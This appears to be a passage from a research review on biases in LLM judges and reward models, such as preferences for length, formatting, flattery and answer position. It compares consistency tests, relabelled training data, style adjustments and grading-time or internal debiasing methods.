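Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs. Judges seem to be inconsistent partly because they change their criteria from pair to pair. Having a judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair reduced instability by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%.

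The two measures overlap heavily. If swapping the order of a pair changes the verdict, no ranking can match both verdicts, so the pair adds at least one violation. With 15 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability of 0.250 guarantees an average of at least 3.75 violations, and its total was only 4.079. The violation count therefore adds little to what the swaps already showed about this judge.

Feng and colleagues' human results show that one person's label on a hard pair is a poor guide to another's. Feng and colleagues take these results as proof that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard, but they gave the two orders of each pair to different people. The 0.332 therefore measures how often two people disagreed, including cases where only one of them called a tie, while Gemini's 0.250 measures how often one judge disagreed with itself. The 6.523 violations also come from combining different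 people's verdicts, so they don't show that any individual's preferences were circular. Bansal and colleagues found a separate problem, which is that the same people's scores and choices contradicted each other.

Feng and colleagues checked whether consistency is a good guide to accuracy by comparing the thirteen judges' results on SAGE with their error rates on benchmarks that have answer keys. They used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and equal 1 if the rankings are identical.

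| Benchmark | Correlation of errors with instability | Correlation of errors with order violations |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial section | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| RewardBench 2 (599 questions) | 0.890 | 0.879 |

These correlations are strong, but they could arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. They don't show that SAGE would detect a consistent bias in a capable judge.

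Feng and colleagues also argue that order violations set a minimum for a judge's errors. The true order of the answers is one of the possible rankings, so a judge whose verdicts can't fit any ranking without at least four changes must have made at least four mistakes. This is right, but violations don't set a maximum, so a judge with none may still have made many mistakes.

### Fine-tuned judges compared with their base models

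Feng and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning makes judges more consistent by running six fine-tuned judges and their base models on the hard version of SAGE.

| Fine-tuned judge | Instability of base model | Instability after fine-tuning | Who labelled the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 3B | 0.687 | 0.490 | Unclear |
| JudgeLRM 3B | 0.687 | 0.757 | GPT-4 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 0.815 | 0.528 | Unclear |
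| JudgeLRM 7B | 0.815 | 0.643 | GPT-4 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.592 | GPT-4 |
| Skywork Critic 8B | 0.573 | 0.440 | Unclear |

Five judges became more consistent, but JudgeLRM 3B became less consistent. Feng and colleagues blame biases it inherited from its training data, and they present their examples from that data as human biases. But the JudgeLRM models learned from the JudgeLM data, which Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that Prometheus 2's training data also came from GPT-4. The comparison therefore includes no judge that clearly learned from human labels.

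JudgeLRM 7B became more consistent after training on the same data, so the data alone can't explain the smaller model's decline. Feng and colleagues suggest that the larger model can cope with flawed examples while the smaller one overfits to them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by retraining the small model on corrected scores. The small model may also have responded badly to reinforcement learning, the method used to train both.

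The paper's three examples of bias, hand-picked from a dataset of 100,000, don't all show a preference for longer answers. In the first, the rambling answer about eggs outscored a plain "no". In the second, a request for a title, GPT-4 gave 10 out of 10 both to a clean title and to one followed by an unrelated poem and part of an essay prompt. In the third, about entering a mansion, a short warning scored 10 and a longer description scored 7, which suggests a preference for brevity.

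JudgeLRM 3B also shows how much the choice of test matters. *JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that the model outperforms GPT-4 on a benchmark with human labels, so a developer who tested only for agreement with those labels would have been satisfied with it. But SAGE found it less consistent than the model it was built from.

### Consistent and wrong

The main objection to SAGE is that a judge can be perfectly consistent and wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks all six answers by length. Swapping the two answers in a pair doesn't change which is longer, and preferences based on length can't be circular, so the judge scores zero for both instability and order violations, better than every model and person in the study. If the shortest answer is the best and the longest is the worst, all 30 of the judge's verdicts could be wrong.

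Strengthening a bias could even improve a judge's result on SAGE. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a small preference for the first position can decide the verdict, so the verdict changes when the answers are swapped. A strong preference for longer answers would outweigh the effect of position and keep the verdict the same. SAGE can't show whether the five fine-tuned judges that became more consistent learned to recognise quality better or learned a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer.

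*Reliability without Validity* reports that judges often have a severe position bias even when they give the same verdict if asked again. SAGE detects that bias by swapping the order of the answers. But it misses preferences for features that don't depend on an answer's position, such as length, confidence and flattery, which are the biases a judge is most likely to have learned from annotators.

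### Combining the tests

A test can expose a bias that judges and annotators share only if it uses a standard free of that bias. When answers can be checked, developers can include pairs in which the suspected bias favors the right answer and pairs in which it favors the wrong one, then report results for the two groups separately. Suppose the shorter answer is right in 50 of the 100 pairs in the earlier example, and the longer answer is right in the other 50.

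| Judge | Accuracy when the shorter answer is right | Accuracy when the longer answer is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Makes 20 mistakes at random | about 80% | about 80% | 80% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The first two judges have the same overall accuracy, but the split shows which one favours length. Running SAGE on the judges as well would help separate erratic judges from biased ones. The judge that always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on SAGE and badly on this test, as you would expect from a strong, stable bias.

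When a question has no checkable answer, developers can collect a second set of labels from people less likely to have the bias, such as experts with time to check sources, and check whether the judge's verdicts match these labels more closely than the original ones. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers and experts disagreed about long wrong answers, so this comparison would have revealed a judge that copied the crowdworkers. Counterfactual pairs can then show how strongly the judge responds to one feature, but someone still has to decide how much that feature should count.

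Existing annotators can sometimes provide the contrast if a bias is common but not universal. Omar and colleagues tested judges on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations and divided its annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only one of them passed in every group. The other three failed narrowly, and some failures could be due to chance because there were so many tests. Still, testing groups separately can reveal disagreements that don't show up when the annotators are pooled.

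Other judges are a poor substitute for an independent standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so agreement between strong judges may partly reflect shared errors. The best judges in *PRIMEAPE* also agreed with one another more than with people.

Letting judges discuss a case doesn't necessarily help. In one debate that Feng and colleagues reproduce, three copies of a model compared answers about tektites, glassy objects that form when a meteorite strike melts rock. The first copy stated confidently but wrongly that the Chicxulub impact had produced none. The other two agreed, and all three rejected the better answer.

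## Trials of corrected labels and training data

A developer who finds that a judge favours long or flattering answers can change the training data and retrain the judge. In most trials, this weakened the targeted bias. It improved the judge's accuracy on ordinary questions much less, and sometimes the judge disagreed with people more often afterwards. Very few trials changed any human labels. Most added answers written by a language model, which can correct a judge but doesn't show what less biased annotators would have achieved.

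### Clearer criteria and better tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the most direct trial of a labelling protocol. The team started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. The same annotators relabelled three separate batches of answer pairs, with more help for each successive batch, and the team trained a reward model with each batch added. The batches contained similar tasks, and reward models trained on them before the relabelling scored within 0.6 points of one another.

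| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus a description of the task and criteria for that question | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

A language model drafted the criteria for each question, describing what a user would want from an answer. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models about other questions, but had to make the decision themselves.

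The gain from plain labelling is small enough that differences between the batches could explain it. Giving annotators tools helped much more than giving them criteria, which fits the finding by Hosking and colleagues that crowdworkers overlook most factual errors in confident answers. An annotator who can't tell whether lightning drains the ground will benefit more from a way to look it up than from a reminder that accuracy matters.

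The team reports only average scores for this trial, which don't show whether the extra help reduced any particular bias. Running the code might have improved the labels on programming questions without changing a preference for longer answers. The language models that annotators consulted also have their own biases.

The team's finished reward models are less swayed by style than their predecessors. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the team's older reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 49.3% of the time, and the new one built on the same model was right 86.5% of the time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested the same two reward models by adding biasing features to pairs they had judged correctly. The features overturned 20.6% of the old model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the new one's. The improvement can't be credited to the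 human protocol alone, because the new model learned from 26 million pairs, most of them checked by language models or other reward models, while the old one learned from about 80,000.

### Scores, choices and written reasons

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected several kinds of label from the same annotators on the same answers. Each annotator scored both answers in a pair on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then chose the better answer, rated it slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. Most pairs had at least three annotators.

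The researchers trained copies of one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of these labels. The table gives each copy's accuracy on all of RewardBench and on its difficult chat questions.

| Training labels | Overall | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all five qualities | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Choices | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7% | 83.5% |
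| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Choices, with the judge writing only its verdict | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Choices and reasons, with the judge writing both | 88.1% | 82.2% |

Judges trained on scores and judges trained on choices were about equally good once the training took account of how strongly annotators preferred an answer. This is a little surprising, because Bansal and colleagues often found the two kinds of label in conflict. Here they agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. The annotators gave both in one sitting, so they may have kept them consistent.

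Scoring each quality separately made no clear difference to accuracy. It might still help with bias, because a developer with a separate verbosity score can decide how much verbosity should count. But annotators don't necessarily judge each quality independently. Hosking and colleagues found that people marked irrelevant answers as less factual. An annotator impressed by a long answer could likewise give it higher scores for helpfulness and correctness.

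Training a judge to imitate annotators' written reasons improved its accuracy on difficult chat questions by about 2 points but lowered its overall accuracy, mostly because it did worse on maths and code. Having to write reasons might also make annotators more careful, but the study couldn't test this because every annotator had to write them.

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to keep annotators from avoiding a choice. Annotators could reject a pair only if neither answer was valid. The data give this decision some support. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

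A little extra length or polish could most easily decide a labeler's choice when the labeler is unsure which response is better. Ghafouri and colleagues point to survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the pattern of answers dramatically. An "unsure" button might keep some weak biases out of the labels, but neither the Skywork team nor Wang and colleagues compared judges trained on labels collected with and without one.

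Both groups trained judges on human labels collected under different protocols, which is the right way to test whether better labelling makes better judges. But neither comparison measured a preference for length, confidence or flattery. *AIR* (2025) also varies the labelling method, using six combinations of guidelines, explanations and single or side-by-side scoring, but its annotators are language models.

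Comparisons between whole datasets suggest that careful data collection improves reward models, especially on hard cases. Wang and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF or either of two other datasets scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

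### Removing disagreement

Developers can also try to correct labels after collecting them. Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar choices for each pair and averaged them. They dropped pairs if even those three choices were far apart (10% of pairs) or if the average was close to zero (another 22%). Agreement between annotators rose from a weighted kappa of 0.49 to 0.88.

Keeping only the three labels that agree most works well against careless clicks, but it can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose four of five annotators slightly prefer a long, wrong answer about lightning to a short, correct one, while the fifth looks up the claim and strongly prefers the correct answer. The rule keeps three of the four matching labels, which agree perfectly, and discards the label from the only annotator who checked. Such cleaning may partly explain the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference.

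Filtering people rather than individual votes has a similar problem if the people who remain share a bias. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking annotators a small subset of questions twice, to keep costs down, and giving less weight to answers that vary without good reason. This could reduce the influence of labels that reflect no real preference, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass the check because their answers are consistent.

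### Controlling for style in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of visitors, who may favour long or heavily formatted answers. In 2024 its operators introduced a ranking that adjusts for this, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Does Style Matter?* They add style to the usual Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

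Style here means length and the amount of markdown formatting. Each feature has its own γ, which measures how much it is associated with winning. A logistic regression estimates the models' strengths and the γs together from all the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. The regression can separate the two because the same model's answers vary in length. If a model does better when its answers are longer than its rival's, the regression attributes the difference to length.

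Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes and its answers are 200 words longer. In the regression, which is fitted to votes on many models, each extra 100 words adds 0.1 to the log-odds of winning. Removing the effect of the extra 200 words lowers A's log-odds from about 0.41 to 0.21, so A would win about 55% of votes if the answers were equally long.

The adjusted ranking is a fair measure of quality only if style has no value of its own. In the regression, γ captures the whole association between length and winning, including any votes that long answers won because they explained more. If half of the 0.1 comes from useful detail, A's adjusted win rate should be about 58% rather than 55%, and the adjustment has penalised A for being helpful. The adjustment also errs in the other direction, because the style features leave out confidence and flattery. If a model flatters people, its strength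 still includes the votes it won that way.

Collecting more votes can't show how much of γ is bias, for the reason *BA-DPO* gives, so someone has to decide how much the extra words help users. A single correction for every kind of question is probably also too crude, since Miroyan and colleagues found that length mattered much less on simple factual questions.

Style control also changes the ranking of chatbots without changing the votes, so a reward model trained on those votes could still learn to favour length. To pass the correction on to a judge, a developer would have to reweight the votes, or include the style terms when training the reward model and leave them out when it scores answers.

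### Removing and reversing labelled pairs

Singhal and colleagues ran one of the few trials that changed a set of human labels and then retrained the judge. They balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers. This eliminated the WebGPT reward model's length bias but left it barely better than guessing, because removing a shortcut doesn't give a judge anything better to learn from.

The Skywork team's curation process discarded 14 million pairs. The team then swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and trained an experimental reward model on these and its 26 million good pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest pairs from 86.5% to 93.5%.

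Some of this improvement could come from more data. But in an earlier test, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, so the swapping probably mattered. This is good evidence that correcting labels can make a judge more accurate and less easily swayed by style.

This result is much weaker evidence about human labels. The team put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage of curation, which produced about a million pairs. The second stage handled the other tens of millions without human annotation. Nearly all the labels that were reversed therefore probably came from models or automatic rules, and models also picked which ones to reverse.

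### Adding examples in which the bias loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose audit found that four reward models tolerate jargon and vagueness more than people do, tried to correct those models. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a given feature. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to exaggerate that feature, and the original winner stayed the winner. For instance, a plain but unhelpful answer about exercise would become an unhelpful answer full of talk about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

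They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the new data wouldn't be too unlike real conversations. They then trained the reward models further, separately for each feature, and retested them on the pairs people had judged.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced average miscalibration, or disagreement with the human majority, from 39.4% to 32.5%. They also reduced the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

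| Exaggerated feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Nearly all of the average improvement comes from vagueness and jargon, which people clearly disliked. For the other three features, the change in miscalibration could be due to chance. The intervals may be wider than necessary, because they were calculated as if the results before and after training came from separate samples, even though the pairs were the same.

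The results for length show that reducing a judge's overall bias doesn't guarantee better verdicts on individual pairs. After training, the reward models picked the padded answer much less often, which brought their overall rate of choosing it closer to people's. But they disagreed with the human majority on almost as many pairs as before. Either they rejected the padded answer on the wrong pairs, or the human votes on these pairs were too noisy for any judge to predict.

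Miscalibration got slightly worse for structure, rising from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, rising from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, but they were still trained on added pairs in which the response with the feature always lost. A developer who uses this method has to know beforehand that the judge overvalues a feature, and even then the training pairs don't show how far to reduce that preference.

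Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained judges on the examples for length, jargon and vagueness together. This lowered the skew for jargon to just over 23%, close to the human rate, and the skew for length to 45.2%, still well above the human rate. General accuracy, measured on RewardBench, fell by only about 0.9% after the combined training and hardly changed after training on one feature at a time.

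Two features of the design may make the method look more effective than it is. GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the test pairs, apparently from the same rewriting instructions, so a reward model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's imitation of jargon rather than jargon in general. The trained reward models were also compared with the same models before any further training. A second comparison group, trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, would show how much of the change came from the exaggerated examples.

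None of this required correcting a human label, so the trial is not evidence that correcting annotators' choices works.

### From general traps to targeted ones

Adding attractive wrong answers is an older idea. The OffsetBias data (Park and colleagues, 2024) pair a good answer with an appealing one that contains a serious error. GPT-4 wrote such answers when instructed to go off topic, get facts wrong or leave the answer incomplete. The Skywork collection includes OffsetBias pairs, so the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues found to be biased had already trained on such pairs.

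*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests a more targeted version alongside a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases, including preferences for length, confident wording, citations, attractive formatting and flattery. The benchmark was built from human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. For style biases, a language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the favoured feature and the better one did not. A rewritten pair was kept only if another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still picked the answer humans had originally chosen.

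Their main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of a judge's correct verdicts on the original pairs that become wrong after the feature is added. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 original pairs and gets 20 of those 80 wrong once the worse answers sound more confident, its rate is 25%.

To make training data, the researchers had GPT-4o write new losing answers that contained subtle errors and deliberately showed a chosen bias. GPT-4o also checked that the original winner was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of new answers that failed this check. They then trained versions of the same small Qwen model with and without the new data. The table also includes a reward model trained with OffsetBias examples.

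| Judge | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, no added examples | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Reward model, OffsetBias examples | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% |
| Reward model, targeted examples | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Fine-tuned judge, no added examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Fine-tuned judge, targeted examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

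This design is stronger than comparing one judge before and after training, because the judges without added examples went through the same kind of training. The targeted examples roughly halved the bias sensitivity rate. OffsetBias examples helped much less, perhaps because their errors don't isolate any particular bias.

Both kinds of judge became about a point less accurate on the original pairs. On four general benchmarks, the reward model with targeted examples did slightly better on three and slightly worse on one, while the fine-tuned judge did worse on all four, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. These changes are small, and losing a human bias may itself lower a judge's score against human labels. Still, there is no sign that removing the biases made the judges better at recognising quality.

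Both judges with targeted examples were more accurate on the biased pairs than on the originals, whereas a judge that ignored the added features would do about equally well on both. The gap was wider with another training objective, at 80.5% on biased pairs and 75.5% on the originals, and a Llama-based reward model scored 83.7% and 77.2%. These judges may have learned to treat a confident tone or a citation as a sign of the worse answer.

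Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no such training, was slightly less accurate on the biased pairs than on the originals, which suggests that rewriting did not make the better answers easier to identify. In JudgeBiasBench's tests of style, the added feature always belongs to the worse answer, so a judge that has become biased against the feature would also score well. Testing the same judges on pairs where the better answer has the citation or the confident tone would show whether they have become neutral or developed the opposite bias.

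### Handing the labelling to a model

*Skywork-Reward-V2* found little benefit from replacing human annotators with language models, which is one way a developer might try to avoid human bias. Adding pairs that language models had checked on their own raised the starting reward model's score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people had checked raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the models unaided, so the human labels were useful even when models did most of the checking.

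Replacing annotators with a model also introduces the model's own preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*, where the model that produces training data is related to the judge that later grades the model trained on it. Suppose a developer trains a small model on answers by GPT-4o, then uses GPT-4o to compare it with a rival. The small model has learned patterns from GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o may favor answers that share them.

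In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. For each pair of judges, they calculated how far each judge's win rate for its own copy exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that copy:

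leakage = (own judge's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

If GPT-4o picks its own copy as the winner 60% of the time and Gemini picks that same copy 40% of the time, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The final score averages this figure with the matching one for Gemini's copy. If both judges favor a copy, that shared advantage largely cancels out, but a high score doesn't show which judge is closer to human opinion.

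The table gives average scores for small models that learned from GPT-4o and Gemini, on two sets of test questions.

| Relation between the source of the training data and the judge | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The same model wrote the answers and judged | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the writer judged | 8.9% |
| An older relative of the writer judged | 2.8% |
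| The same model supplied only preference labels and judged | 5.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to replacing annotators. In that condition, the small models learned first from answers written by people, then from GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of answers. Leakage was much lower than when the small models imitated whole answers, which suggests that they pick up more of a model's habits from its text than from its verdicts. Leakage isn't inevitable, since it was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama.

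Style accounts for much of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had a similar effect. The judges could not reliably recognise answers from their own copies, so the favouritism doesn't seem to depend on recognition.

These experiments trained models to write answers. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges instead. They had GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 each choose the winners in the same set of answer pairs and write out reasons. They then trained a small Mistral model on each version, measured how often it agreed with people on MT-Bench, and tested it on OffsetBias pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer.

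| Source of the judge's training labels and reasons | Agreement with people | Accuracy when GPT-4's answer is worse |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Mistral model) | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4, corrected with help from GPT-3.5 | 71.5% | 39.1% |

Training on labels and reasons from either model made the judge agree with people far more often, but made it worse at rejecting GPT-4's faulty answers. The decline was largest with GPT-4's labels and reasons. Since the answer pairs and the base model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the judge learned its preference for GPT-4's answers from the training labels and reasons. But GPT-4's faulty answers were designed to look appealing, so the judge may have learned to favour polish in general rather than GPT-4's answers in particular.

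Both the verdicts and the reasons in the training data affected the judges' accuracy. When Liu and colleagues kept only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, the judge trained on GPT-4's reasons was still less accurate on the faulty answers than the one trained on GPT-3.5's (18.0% against 23.0%). In their published examples, GPT-4 praises depth and citations, and the judge trained on its reasons overlooks that an answer is off topic.

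AGDe-Judge, in the last row of the table, corrects both the labels and the reasons given for them. Liu and colleagues first trained a small model on pairs where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed, and used it to estimate how much better each winner was than the loser. They dropped pairs where the gap was small or the model rated the loser higher. GPT-3.5 then listed the serious flaws in both answers and revised GPT-4's reasons to account for them. Correcting only the labels raised accuracy on the faulty answers from 18.2% to 27.4%, and correcting only the reasons raised it to 33.5%.

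AGDe-Judge also agreed with human or model labels slightly more often than the uncorrected judge on five of the six general benchmarks. Its accuracy on the faulty answers depended heavily on how large a gap the researchers required, and was only 27.7% with a lower threshold than the one they chose and 23.9% with a higher one. Even at its best, the corrected judge picked GPT-4's worse answer more often than not, and it was only 7 percentage points more accurate on these pairs than the Mistral model was before it was trained as a judge.

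## Corrections to a finished judge, and biases that take their place

Many people who use a judge can't clean its training labels, because the company that trained it hasn't released the data. They can still change how they ask for verdicts, adjust the results afterwards or, if the weights are public, alter the judge's internal workings. As with adding training examples, reducing a bias in these ways gives little evidence about whether it came from people.

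### Corrections at grading time

The most common correction is order swapping. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if its verdicts differ. Developers can also change the prompt to warn the judge about a particular bias, give it criteria to score, or have it write out its reasoning before the verdict. A judge that has to examine an answer's claims first may be less swayed by its length and confident tone.

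Developers can also adjust the totals without changing individual verdicts. In 2024 AlpacaEval's developers introduced length-controlled win rates for the benchmark, in which a judge model compares chatbots' answers with those of a fixed rival. A regression estimates how much differences in length affect the judge's choices, and the published win rate is its prediction for answers of equal length. Like the style control on Chatbot Arena, this can penalise useful detail. Lamparth and colleagues add that the adjusted win rate still changes with answer length.

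Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on the five judges from the markdown test. One trial measured how often each judge agreed with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Another used 200 of LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The table shows the change in agreement from the plain prompt, in percentage points. The combined strategy asks for reasoning and scores on five criteria, with each pair shown in both orders.

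| Judge | MT-Bench, order swapping | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, order swapping | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
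| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

On MT-Bench, Claude started lowest and gained most, rising from 58.0% to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reached the highest agreement of any combination, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Both gains remain significant after adjusting for the 20 statistical comparisons, as does Claude's gain from reasoning alone. No strategy significantly improved GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a trial of this size could easily miss an effect smaller than 4 or 5 points.

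Order swapping lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, and three of the drops were significant. Part of the reason is how the trial counted ties. If a judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, a single comparison is right half the time. Swapping turns the verdict into a tie, which always counts as wrong on LLMBar because every pair has a better answer. A tie can be correct on MT-Bench, whose human labels include ties. So the drop on LLMBar doesn't necessarily mean that the judges understood the answers less well, and some developers would rather have a tie than a verdict that depends on the order.

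A judge can also come to agree more with people without becoming less biased. Soumik measured each judge's preference for markdown as the share of pairs in which it chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. Reasoning reduced this from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the combined strategy, which gave Claude its 11.5-point gain on MT-Bench, raised Claude's preference for markdown to 0.73. Since people may share that preference, it's unclear how much of the gain reflects better judgement. No strategy reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

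### Asking a judge to check itself

A more recent trial mostly avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on seven biases, with 500 items for each. For three of the biases, they had a language model rewrite the answers so that the wrong one had an attractive feature and the right one lacked it. For example, a wrong answer might cite an invented study from a famous university.

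They compared two corrections that need no training. One is to warn the judge about the specific bias before it decides. The other, which they call self-debiasing, is to have the judge give a verdict, analyse whether the bias affected it and then decide again. The table shows accuracy on two of the biases.

| Bias tested | Judge | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
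| Invented references | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Invented references | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 points. The warning improved 13, left one unchanged and made seven worse by less than 2 points each. It slightly lowered all three judges' accuracy on the formatting test.

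The warning worked better than self-debiasing against fabricated references. Claude gave 106 wrong verdicts on that test under the plain prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-debiasing corrected 28. When self-debiasing failed, the judge typically identified the reference as fabricated but still classified its verdict as unbiased, on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

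Yin and colleagues also tried a separate model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the seven biases and advise the judge. On the three biases it hadn't been trained on, its advice lowered accuracy in five of nine cases. The advice also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, although position bias was one of the four the model had been trained to detect.

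Correction also works better when the prompt names the bias. Asking Claude to consider whether some unnamed systematic bias had affected its verdict barely raised its accuracy on the length test, from 94.0% with the plain prompt to 94.8%. Naming length raised it to 98.6%, and listing all seven biases raised it to 97.8%. A developer can therefore improve a judge's accuracy by listing likely biases, without knowing exactly which one it has.

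These results may overstate how well the corrections work. Yin and colleagues tested references, confident wording and formatting only on pairs in which the wrong answer had the attractive feature, as in JudgeBiasBench's tests of style. A judge could therefore score well on the reference test by marking down every answer with references.

Confident wording rarely misled these judges, even with the plain prompt. They chose the right answer 92% to 99% of the time and seem to have done much better than the crowdworkers who missed errors in authoritative answers. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark from 2022, so the judges may have already known the answers. A confident tone probably has more influence when a judge doesn't know the answer.

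### Switching off a bias inside the judge

If a judge's weights are public, researchers can try to remove a bias from its internal calculations. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tried this with 41 open-weight judges in *Opening LLM Judges*. Attention heads are the components of a judge that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off the heads that contributed most to position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads identified on one benchmark reduced position bias by 51% on others.

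For length, Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the activations that tracks how long an answer is, and removed whatever lay along it. For a single direction u with a length of 1, the calculation is

new activation = old activation − (old activation · u) × u

The dot product measures how far the activation extends along u, so the new activation has no component in that direction. Removing that component changed the judges' length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers.

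Agreement with human labels stayed the same, which is hard to interpret. The judges may have improved on some pairs but stopped matching the annotators' own length bias on others, or length may rarely have decided their verdicts.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that removing one bias can expose another. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, 50 judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging each judge's results over both answer orders lowered this to 45.6%. Position bias had been masking some of the length bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is right about half the time, which is better than reliably picking the appealing wrong answer.

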